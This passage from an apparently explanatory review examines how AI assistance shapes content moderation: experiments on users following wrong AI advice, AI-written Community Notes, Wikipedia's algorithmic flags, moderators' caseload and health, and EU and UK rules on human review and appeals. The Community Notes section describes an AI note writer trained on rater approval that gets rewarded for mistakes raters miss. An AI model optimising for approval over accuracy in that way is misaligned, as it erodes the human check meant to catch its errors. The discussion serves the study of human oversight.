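Schroeder and colleagues couldn't measure how often people followed bad advice because they had no correct answers to compare with. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) could measure this because they decided when the advice would be wrong. The 450 participants, recruited online in Germany, acted as users filing reports of illegal content, not as moderators. Each looked through 12 posts on an imitation social network and had to choose which provision of German criminal law each of the two illegal posts broke.

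A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one provision highlighted as the AI's suggestion, with a short justification. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. The AI's advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

| | One recommended provision | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
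| Correct choices when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference when the advice was wrong is large and clear, which is impressive because even the balanced version gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision. The 4.7-point difference when the advice was correct could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the two versions are equally good in that case.

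If both differences are taken at face value, the better design depends on how often the model is right. Write p for the share of cases in which its advice is correct. The two designs give equally accurate results when:

86.7p + 46.0(1 − p) = 82.0p + 74.0(1 − p)

The solution is p ≈ 0.86. Above this accuracy, the single recommendation would produce more correct answers overall than the balanced version, but it would still let through more of the model's mistakes. A platform that wants people to catch those mistakes could reasonably choose the balanced version even if it slightly lowers average accuracy.

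Wrong advice did the most damage when it was nearly right, for example when it named the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech, and the least when it named an irrelevant law. Human checks are therefore weakest against plausible errors, where they are most needed, since absurd ones are easy to spot anyway.

The experiment doesn't separate anchoring from persuasion, because the single recommendation came with both a highlighted answer and a reason for it. Some of the alternatives in the balanced version had only minimal or placeholder arguments, so a version with full arguments for every alternative might be harder to use.

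Better choices also didn't lead to better explanations or milder penalties. Sekwenz and colleagues write in their summary that a single recommendation can make users' written reasons worse than no help, but they found no reliable difference between the groups. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of participants with the balanced version and 82% of those with the single recommendation chose a severe action such as removal. That difference could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that weighing several arguments makes people more lenient.

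### When do explanations help?

Explanations sometimes helped people use AI advice efficiently and sometimes made them follow wrong advice more often, according to the review of earlier research in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with AI advice. Those who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and corrected it 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With an explanation written by a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. The explanation helped people recognise good advice and reject bad advice, but they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

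A likely reason is that someone answering a logic question can check each step of an explanation against the text. Explanations of moderation decisions are often harder to check. To verify an explanation that an author "is mocking the victim", the reviewer may need to see the earlier conversation. A sensible guess is that explanations help when they direct the reviewer to evidence, and mislead when the reviewer has to trust them without checking.

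Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, examined how people use advice they believe comes from AI. They recruited 50 people to judge disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site, and gave half of them advice. The participants thought an AI had written it, but the researchers had composed it from the judgments and reasons of the site's own volunteer reviewers. This kept the quality of the advice high, but the study can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the "AI" label, because nobody received the same advice under a human name.

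The researchers also added details to the disputes that had no bearing on the facts, such as a claim that "this is the platform's rule" or a promise of compensation. Without advice, five of the ten kinds of detail shifted participants' decisions in favour of the business. The advice weakened four of these biases, and participants said it brought them back to the points in dispute. But it strengthened the effect of citing a rule and created a new bias towards the business when a statement contained a web link, even though the links led nowhere. One participant trusted the links because of "the verification by AI", although no verification had taken place.

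That is a clear example of automation bias, in which a person skips a check because they assume the machine has done it. The numbers are somewhat uncertain because the study compared many conditions with only 25 people in each, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. The participants were also deciding whom to support in a dispute rather than whether a post broke a rule.

### Professional moderators

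Few published experiments involve professional moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports one with 25 experienced Snapchat moderators. Each judged 2,400 English posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant words highlighted and tagged, for instance as the target of an insult or a dehumanising comparison.

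The study's main aim was to measure speed. Moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average. The highlighted explanations saved them 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which is about 22 minutes per thousand posts. The rule text saved no time. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they had looked at the rule text only when in doubt, and another 12% had ignored it, presumably because they already knew the rules. Sixty percent used the highlighted explanations consistently.

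The moderators were no less accurate with either kind of explanation than without one. This is mildly reassuring, but overall accuracy is a weak test here because about 90% of the posts broke the rules. A moderator who answered "violation" every time would have scored about 90%, and the moderators' scores without explanations ranged from 73% to 92%.

To test whether moderators resist wrong advice, the researchers included two kinds of error. A tenth of the posts broke the rules but came with a wrong explanation. These are a weak test, because a moderator who accepted the flag without reading anything would still have been right. Another tenth were permitted posts presented as violations, which are a more useful test. Accuracy on these posts didn't change significantly either. Each setting had about 2,000 judgments of such posts (25 moderators and 80 posts), so a large drop in accuracy would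 probably have shown up, but a small one might not have.

Professionals may be harder to mislead than crowdworkers. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Han Wang and others, which found that wrong explanations could change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful. They also cite evidence that non-professionals quite often change their opinion of the same post over time without any new information, so explanations don't cause every change of mind.

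But the Snapchat experiment can't show how moderators respond to a language model. The explanations came from a human-annotated dataset, because the best software at the time was too inaccurate. They were highlighted words and short tags, which leave much less room for persuasion than a paragraph of confident reasoning. The moderators also knew they were in a study, so they may have been more careful than on an ordinary shift.

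Participants in the reporting experiment spent more than three minutes on a report. A moderator who has 18 seconds for each post can't read arguments for and against several rules, so moderators working through an ordinary review queue may not reach the 74% found in that experiment. No experiment seems to have shown working moderators a current language model's wrong verdicts and counted how many they caught.

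### Raters who judge AI-written notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, provides evidence from a live platform. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, which are labeled as AI-written. Raters don't remove posts, but they decide whether an AI-written note is shown to everyone. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a proposal for this kind of system, describes them as its "sole arbiters".

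For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage was smaller among raters further from the centre, especially on the right. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, a difference the researchers attribute mainly to rules that made AI writers start later.

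Among ratings that found some fault with a note, 37% of those for AI notes called the note unnecessary, compared with 26% for human notes. This often happened when the AI had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim. But raters were more likely to praise the sources in AI notes than those in human notes, and the AI's sources also scored somewhat higher for reliability in an independent rating of news sites. Raters therefore didn't prefer the AI notes just because the writing was polished, and by a standard measure those notes were harder to read.

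A note that raters find helpful may still be inaccurate. Raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, but a rater can find a note convincing without opening its sources. Li and Bakker didn't include notes they knew to be false, so they can't say how many false notes the raters would have caught.

This matters more as AI writers learn what raters like. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest AI writer, which their team at X built. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed to everyone. The team trained one of its models on notes people had found helpful. Other models predict whether raters will approve a draft, and the system deletes notes that receive poor early ratings.

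Training on raters' approval should make the notes better in many ways, since raters dislike mistakes they notice. But it also rewards any mistake they fail to notice. As a model gets better at predicting what people will approve, their approval becomes weaker evidence that a note is true.

Anchoring may also affect the notes that people write. When the AI writer and someone else both propose a note on a post, the AI's note comes first 60% of the time. Of the posts with a note that X shows to everyone, 42% have no human proposal. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw the AI's note, found it helpful and did not want to write another. It is also possible that volunteers who read the AI's note first stop looking for other problems with the post. X could test this by hiding the AI's note from a random group of volunteers for the first hour and comparing their notes with those of other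 volunteers.

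## How does automation change moderators' caseload, skills and health?

A model can influence moderators without recommending anything, because it often determines which posts they look at. Moderators surveyed by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan used Reddit's review queue mainly to check posts that automatic filters had already removed. Several noted that these posts appear nowhere else. A harmful post that the filters let through reaches the queue only if somebody reports it.

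### Coloured flags on Wikipedia

The best evidence on how such selection affects decisions comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers look through lists of recent edits and revert (undo) the bad ones. An optional tool called RCFilters puts a coloured flag beside edits that a machine-learning model scores as likely damaging. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied the tool in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. Halfaker had helped develop the scoring model.

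The model gives each edit a score from 0 to 1. Above one cut-off, the edit gets a yellow flag for "maybe damaging". Higher cut-offs trigger an orange flag for "likely damaging" and a red one for "very likely damaging". The cut-offs are arbitrary, so the researchers could estimate a flag's effect by comparing edits just above and just below one, as in the Facebook study of deleted comments. These are the estimates for English Wikipedia:

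| Flag | Editors | Reverted just below the cut-off | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | All | about 6% | about 17% |
| | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | All | about 25% | about 47% |
| | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Very likely damaging | All | about 73% | about 80% |

The yellow flag tripled the share of edits that volunteers reverted, so without it about two-thirds of those edits would have stayed up. Some of the extra reverts may have been mistakes, because the flag both drew attention to an edit and marked it as possibly bad. The study can't separate these two effects.

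The results for unregistered Wikipedia editors, who appear under an IP address instead of a username, mostly contradict critics' fear that flags will make things worse for people whom moderators already distrust. Near the orange cut-off, volunteers reverted unregistered editors' unflagged edits 18 percentage points more often than registered editors' edits with similar scores. With the flag, the gap was about 6 points, mainly because volunteers started to catch registered editors' bad edits. The gap narrowed even though the model itself was biased against unregistered editors.

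Treatment can become more even without mistakes becoming rarer. The researchers estimated unfair reverts by counting those that a third editor later undid. Near the orange cut-off, these fell from 3.08% to 2.81% of reverts of unregistered editors' work, which the researchers take as evidence of greater fairness. But flagged edits were reverted much more often, so the figures imply about 14 disputed reverts per 1,000 edits with the flag, compared with 10 without it. Third editors who saw the flag may also have been less willing to undo a revert.

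There is more evidence for this fear among registered editors who had no user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile and a sign of experience. The yellow flag raised the rate at which volunteers reverted their edits from 5.6% to 18.1%, compared with 4.0% to 7.4% for editors with a page. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that volunteers may not have been especially suspicious of these editors before, so the flag added the model's bias without correcting much human bias. This difference did not appear at the higher cut-offs. The red flag affected unregistered editors more than registered ones, but that result is less reliable because bots revert edits at that level in some Wikipedia editions.

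The scoring model was a set of decision trees, much simpler than a language model. A cut-off should have the same effect with a language model, because the effect depends on which edits people look at, not on how the software calculates the score. The effect could be stronger on a commercial platform, where a contractor may see only the queue, while Wikipedia's volunteers can still browse unflagged edits. The findings on fairness are harder to apply to language models, because a model that receives an account's bio and follower count, as in Meta's prompt template, might flag newcomers more or less readily than people do.

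TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest sorting edits by score instead of flagging everything above a cut-off, so that moderators' attention decreases gradually as scores fall. This would work less well with language models that reason before they answer, because nearly all their scores are close to 0 or 1.

### What is left for people

Platforms usually automate the clearest cases first. PhotoDNA, for example, recognises known images of child sexual abuse, and the Wikipedia bot ClueBot NG reverts obvious vandalism. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of moderators' wellbeing, describes how YouTube and Spotify leave ambiguous comments to people. It also cites X's 2024 transparency report, in which human moderators were involved in 99.75% of more than two million removals for hate speech. TikTok's figure of 97% automated removals covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't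 conflict with X's figure.

The remaining cases are therefore harder on average, but not necessarily more disturbing. Software that detects copies can spare moderators some of the worst images, but a moderator may still have to review new footage of an assault. How much each moderator sees also depends on staffing.

Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts per shift. Of these, 800 are easy and take 10 seconds each, and 200 are hard and take a minute each. One in 20 easy posts and one in four hard posts are disturbing. Software then takes over all the easy posts, and the platform cuts staff until every shift is full again.

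| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per moderator per shift | 1,000 | 333 |
| Hard posts per moderator per shift | 200 | 333 |
| Disturbing posts per moderator per shift | 90 | 83 |
| Disturbing posts that any moderator sees, per 1,000 posts received | 90 | 50 |

Moderators as a group see 44% fewer disturbing posts, but each one who keeps the job sees only 8% fewer and has to decide two-thirds more hard cases. If the platform had kept all its staff, each moderator would have seen 50 disturbing posts instead of 83. A company could truthfully announce that AI had cut its workers' exposure by 44% even though exposure had barely changed for each remaining moderator.

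Moderators who see only suspicious posts also have fewer ordinary ones for comparison. They might come to expect violations and judge a rough joke too harshly, or get so used to abuse that milder insults seem acceptable. There is little evidence on either effect, but one participant in the HateBuffer study described something similar. After reading comments attacking some baseball players, the participant began to wonder whether the players really had done something wrong.

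Posts that the model wrongly cleared are missing from the queue too, so moderators may not learn a new code word, like "gardening" in the earlier example, until someone reports a post containing it.

### Do moderators lose skill?

No study seems to have directly tested whether moderators become worse at judging posts after working with AI. The concern comes from research on other kinds of automation. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) traces it to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" (1983), the argument that more reliable systems leave their operators less able to step in when something fails.

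The closest evidence is an analogy from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and others of experienced endoscopists, who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the endoscopists found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before.

That is a drop of about a fifth, but the study wasn't randomised and its critics have good objections. It covered only 19 endoscopists, and the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. The result is a reason to test moderators, but it is weak evidence of what such a test would find.

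The work also differs, because an endoscopist searches for something easy to overlook, while a moderator usually judges a post that is already on the screen. Moderators who decide hard cases all day still get plenty of practice at judging but less at spotting violations that no software has flagged, so the skill of spotting them seems more at risk. Research on pilots, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also reviews, suggests a similar split, with automation leaving their manual skills largely intact but weakening their ability to keep track of a situation and work out what had gone wrong.

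Many moderators may not stay long enough to lose much skill. Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed moderators at one company for *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* and found that they had been in the role for an average of 21 months. A more realistic worry might be that newcomers never become skilled if automation takes the easy cases, which are a natural way to learn a rule. A platform could keep some easy cases for trainees, but *Managing the Human Fallback* points out that giving work to someone less accurate than the AI makes results worse now in return for better skills later.

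### How harmful is the work?

Many moderators report serious distress, but estimates depend heavily on the method. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area and compared them with 26 people in data labelling or technical support.

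About 26% of the moderators in each sample scored above the questionnaire cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 42–49% above the cut-off for depression. Trained interviewers found PTSD in only one of the 19 Seattle moderators. Three had a current mood disorder, compared with nobody in the other jobs. The paper says that moderators were eight times as likely to have such a disorder, but that ratio is based on three people. The questionnaire results are better read as signs of distress than as diagnoses. The researchers didn't assess anyone before they became a moderator, so some problems may have started earlier.

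Whether AI could help moderators depends partly on whether seeing less disturbing material improves their health. Gauthier and colleagues found that daily hours of exposure to it did not reliably predict symptoms of PTSD or depression. Stress, negative thoughts and avoidant coping, such as drinking or denial, were better predictors. Poor workplace culture was also associated with more depression.

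Spence and DeMarco found a clearer link between exposure and distress. Their survey reached 160 of the company's roughly 200 moderators, and 24% had moderate to severe distress. Those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly were hardly less distressed than the weekly or monthly group.

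These findings are compatible because most of the moderators in the study by Gauthier and colleagues spent around four hours a day or less on distressing content, so it provides little evidence about larger differences in exposure. Cutting exposure from three hours a day to two might do little, while going from daily to weekly exposure might help a lot. If so, the moderators in the example, who still see 83 disturbing posts every shift, would gain very little from automation. But Spence and DeMarco asked how often people saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more content distressing.

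No study seems to have tracked moderators' health while their platform automated more of the work. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that long-term studies of moderators' exposure are limited in any case.

### HateBuffer: softening what moderators read

AI can also alter the appearance of disturbing content. In earlier experiments that Park and colleagues review, blurring images or converting them to greyscale improved moderators' emotional responses without reducing their accuracy. HateBuffer does something similar with text. It covers the name of the targeted group and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones written by GPT-4o. Moderators can click to see the original wording.

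The researchers asked 80 Korean speakers to moderate 100 news comments, half of them hateful. They divided the participants into four groups of 20:

| | Original text | Target hidden | Wording softened | Both, with originals on click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood before (−24 to +24) | 12.0 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Mood after | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Fatigue after (higher is worse) | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
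| Rated severity of hateful comments (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Recall | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Average time, in minutes | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

The altered comments seemed less hateful, but the people who read them felt no better. Mood fell sharply in every group. The differences between groups in accuracy, recall, and mood and fatigue afterwards could all be due to chance, although the paper's abstract mentions a slight increase in recall. Yet 75% of participants who rated the softened wording said it had protected their wellbeing, so a platform that only asked its moderators whether they liked such a tool could easily conclude that it worked.

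Participants with softened wording took about 40% longer, and the extra time with the comments may have cancelled out some of the benefit. With 20 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement. Only 11 of the 80 had ever moderated an online community, and a single session can't show what happens over months of work. The researchers also chose the best paraphrases by hand. On a live platform, the model might soften a threat so much that a moderator leaves it up.

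### Speed targets and pressure to agree

Moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds per decision, according to research that Spence and DeMarco cite. Automation can make an unchanged time target much harder to meet, because it removes the easy posts. In the caseload example, the average post took 20 seconds before automation. If the platform kept that as its target, moderators would have a third of the time that the remaining posts require, and no time for a tool like HateBuffer.

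Zhang (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, argues without giving data that early automation may have led to harsher treatment of moderators, who had to work faster without more support. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) calls on companies to explain their targets clearly and let moderators question unreasonable ones. But moderators may have good reason to keep quiet. The Bureau reports that after lawsuits in Kenya, Meta moved its African moderation work to Ghana, where conditions were even worse.

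It is unclear whether any platform grades moderators by how often they agree with a model. Such a score would be a bad measure of quality. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer would miss a target of 90% agreement, while the reviewer who accepted most of the model's answers without checking them would meet it.

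## What makes human review a real check, and when does the law require it?

A platform can employ thousands of reviewers and still correct few of its model's mistakes if the reviewers are rushed or see only the cases that the model sends them. If review exists only to catch errors, a platform can reasonably drop it once a model makes fewer errors than people do. But a more accurate model can't fully replace review that also gives users a hearing and a reason for the decision.

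### Are people bad at the job?

Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content policies and later co-led the CoPE project, thinks people moderate content badly. He argued this in a Harvard talk, which Iyer (2024) published in *Transcript*.

Willner distinguishes choosing values from classifying posts. He argues that deciding whether mothers should be able to post breastfeeding photos on Facebook was never hard, but the company struggled to get moderators to tell those photos from other nudity. He attributes this to ordinary human limits. A moderator who makes a thousand decisions a day can't work from more than about six pages of rules. Moderators get tired and bored, apply a rough version of the rule from memory, and can't say the next day why they removed a post. Moderators on Airbnb's outsourced safety teams stayed about nine months on average, which left little time to build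 expertise.

In one of his examples, Facebook asked 12 employees with a year's experience to decide separately which images to report to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. They agreed only about 40% of the time.

Willner doesn't define agreement, but the 40% is probably the share of images on which all 12 employees agreed. When 12 people choose between two options, the average agreement between pairs can't fall below 45%, even if the group splits six to six. If each employee were right 93% of the time and their errors were independent, all 12 would be right on 0.93¹² of the images, or about 42%. Each employee may therefore have been a good judge, even though the group often failed to agree unanimously under a seemingly obvious rule.

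Willner reports that GPT-4, working from a written policy, matched his decisions more than 90% of the time after a week or two of work. The result is promising, but he helped adjust the setup, so it was not an independent test.

He makes a moral argument too. Better pay and counselling for moderators are worthwhile, he says, but providing them is like designing a better radiation suit for work a robot could do. He also objects to recruiting reviewers from the groups under attack, because that makes victims of abuse read more of it.

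Willner concedes that models make mistakes and have biases, that everyday language is too vague for any system to classify precisely, and that governments can use the same tools for censorship and surveillance. He argues that one model's biases stay the same long enough to study, while a workforce that turns over every nine months has different biases each year. That holds only if the platform keeps the same model version. He objects to using people as front-line sorters, but he still expects them to oversee these systems.

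### Why accuracy may not be enough

Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that researchers pay too much attention to accuracy. Platforms hold great power over speech, but they did not get it from a constitution or an election. Huang thinks moderation should therefore aim at legitimacy, meaning that the people subject to this power have good reason to accept it.

For easy cases, Huang largely agrees that users want a correct answer quickly. A case becomes hard for one of four reasons:

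- **The facts or context are unclear.** "William is such a Cheesehead" is a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan in the United States, but a Dutch reader may recognise a wartime insult.
- **The rule is vague.** Meta banned "support" and "praise" for dangerous people without giving examples of either, and removed a post that wrongly attributed a quotation to Joseph Goebbels.
- **Two rules conflict.** The famous "Napalm Girl" photograph shows a naked child, but it also documents the Vietnam War.
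- **The rule's wording conflicts with its purpose or with a higher principle.** Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board found that the removal followed the rule but overturned it because it violated Facebook's values and human-rights law.

In hard cases, reasonable people may never agree on the right answer. Huang counted 43 free-speech decisions by the US Supreme Court over 20 years, of which 26 had a dissent and seven were decided five to four. A platform can still explain its decision properly and let the user respond. Huang would give the hard cases to well-trained experts and use models to help find the cases, gather context and draft explanations.

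Huang concedes that experts are far too slow and expensive to handle everything, and that language models are faster than people and may be more accurate than lightly trained reviewers. He also doubts that language models are worth their cost and delay in easy cases. This objection is weaker for small models such as CoPE.

Willner and Huang interpret the Napalm Girl case differently. Willner treats it as a problem of memory. Everyone agrees that Facebook should allow Pulitzer-winning photographs, so moderators need to know which photographs those are. A model with access to a list would solve this. Huang treats it as a conflict between protecting children and informing the public, in which someone has to justify the choice. Willner's account works for a photograph that is already famous, but less well for a similar one taken yesterday, because no list contains it.

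Huang suggests that a model could write the explanation for a decision that a person or another system made, and notes that users may find it convincing. But even a convincing explanation doesn't justify a decision if it is unrelated to how the decision was made.

The two arguments mostly apply to different cases. For spam, human review is worth its cost only if it reduces errors. In disputes over satire or war footage, a reviewer also has to consider what the user says and give honest reasons. In either case, the reviewer needs enough context and time to form an independent view, and the authority to change the result.

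### What EU law requires

EU law contains a duty to handle complaints with human involvement, but no general duty to have a person review every removal. The main provisions of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) are:

| Provision | What the platform must do | Must a person examine the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Report at least yearly on its automated moderation, including its purposes, accuracy, possible error rate and safeguards | No |
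| Article 17 | Give affected users clear and specific reasons, including any use of automation to find the post or make the decision | No |
| Article 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months and decide them under the supervision of qualified staff, "not solely on the basis of automated means" | Disputed |
| Article 21 | Engage in good faith with a certified out-of-court body if a user takes the dispute there | The outside body reviews it, but cannot bind the platform |

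Small companies are exempt from most of these duties but must still give reasons. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report twice a year and to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language.

The EU's Digital Services Act allows a platform to remove posts without human review. Articles 15 and 17 require the platform to disclose the automation, and Article 20 requires human involvement only once somebody complains. According to Social Media Today, TikTok made 94.1% of its EU removals in the first half of 2026 without human review.

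It is uncertain how much human attention a complaint must get. According to a Verfassungsblog analysis (2024), the words "under the supervision of" in Article 20 seem to leave room for a high-level role, in which staff oversee a system without reading each complaint. But Recital 58, part of the Act's introductory explanation, calls for complaint systems that are "subject to human review where automated means are used". A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

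Platforms could meet the stricter reading, though it would be expensive. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms reported outcomes for 45.3 million complaints. Spending one minute on each would take about 755,000 hours, or roughly 840 people working full time for six months. Hard cases need more than a minute, but spending five minutes on every complaint would take about 4,200 people across all these companies. Meta alone recently reported about 5,900 EU moderation staff, down from about 7,700 in March 2026, according to Social Media Today.

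A complaint system can also fail users regardless of who decides the complaints. The law firm Slaughter and May reports a preliminary finding by the European Commission that Meta had not given users a compliant way to challenge moderation decisions. The finding is not final, and Meta can respond to it.

### The limits of data-protection law

The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, comes closer to granting a right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

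Most removals probably don't meet that test. Losing one comment is rarely serious enough, but losing an account that provides someone's income may well be. There are also exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A platform could argue that it needs automated enforcement to perform its contract with users. If that argument succeeded, the user could still ask for human intervention and contest the decision, but only after losing the account.

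Adding a reviewer who approves everything may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automatically calculated credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case did not concern moderation, but by analogy, a model's output might count as the decision when reviewers almost always follow it.

Other data-protection duties concern the system as a whole. According to Mondaq, the European Data Protection Board says in its guidelines that platforms that voluntarily search for illegal content may have to assess the privacy risks, because the search involves automated decisions and systematic monitoring. This assessment could improve the system's design, but it does not give individual users a second decision on their case. The law may also change. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working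 Document* (2025) accompanied a proposal to amend the GDPR and other digital laws.

### The UK position

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to run an accessible complaints procedure and take appropriate action on complaints, including those from users who object to a post being removed as illegal. It doesn't require a person to decide these complaints.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. A company may generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive information such as religion or political opinions. These limits could affect moderation because many posts reveal such information.

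If a reviewer clicks "approve" without reading the post, that would probably not count as "meaningful human involvement". But the platform doesn't have to provide such involvement when a removal has no significant effect on the author.

### How often do users win?

The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and that platforms have reversed 30% of them. The share was higher in the second half of 2025, when very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of complaints with a disclosed outcome, according to Maynard's tally of their reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

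Platforms vary widely around that average. TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6% and the shopping site SHEIN 93.5%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but didn't report their outcomes. The companies also count complaints differently. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for submitting manifestly unfounded complaints, so its low rate may partly reflect a large number of poor ones. A shop on SHEIN may win by sending a document that the platform hadn't seen, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the original decision was careless.

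Very few users take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision.

That 85.5% probably overstates how often an outside reviewer looked at a post and disagreed with the platform. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, but 72% were default decisions, issued in the user's favour because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Platforms lost 88% of cases overall and 59% of those where the centre could review the content.

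In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report a similar gap at User Rights, a German dispute body. It found against platforms in 84.4% of all concluded cases and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. Some of the researchers work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so both groups have an interest in showing that outside review is useful.

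| Who decided | Period | Type of case | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large platforms themselves | July–December 2025 | Internal complaints with a disclosed outcome | 39% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025–March 2026 | Removed posts, content reviewed | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025–March 2026 | Posts left up, content reviewed | 63% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025–March 2026 | Suspended accounts, content reviewed | 35% |
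| User Rights | 2025 | Substantive legal review | 72% |

The figure for suspended accounts is the least reliable. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but reviewed the content in fewer than 150, and nobody knows whether the others were similar.

A user who wins may also see no change, because the decisions aren't binding. According to Eder and colleagues, the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three groups that campaign against hate speech, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Its decisions took 65 days on average, and by then most posts have lost their audience.

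One result supports Huang's emphasis on letting users speak. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a case, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform then corrected its own decision. The explanation may have supplied missing context, or a careful employee may have been looking at the post for the first time.

### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025 look contradictory. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok claims that later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, but it reversed its original decision in 46.2% of the complaints it ruled on.

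Both figures could be correct, because people are more likely to complain about a wrong decision. Write e for the share of all decisions that are wrong, R for the share of complaints that succeed, and k for how many times likelier users are to complain about a wrong decision than a right one. If the platform decides every complaint correctly, then:

R / (1 − R) = k × e / (1 − e)

With a reversal rate R of 46.2% and an error rate e of 2.4%, k is about 35, meaning users would have to be about 35 times as likely to complain about wrong decisions as about right ones. That ratio is high, but many people who post obvious spam probably never complain. If k were 5, the same reversal rate would imply that about 15% of decisions were wrong. If users were equally likely to complain about right and wrong decisions, it would imply that about 46% were wrong.

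The reversal rate can't show whether TikTok's 97.6% figure is right, because the complaints also cover human decisions and other kinds of action, and TikTok may make mistakes when it rules on complaints. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated nearly 5% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, about twice the error rate that the 97.6% figure implies. But the worldwide figure covers a different area and includes removals by people.

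The reversal rate on appeal can fall because appealing has become harder, even though the model makes just as many mistakes. If a platform hides the appeal button, for example, users with strong cases may give up while those who appeal everything persist.

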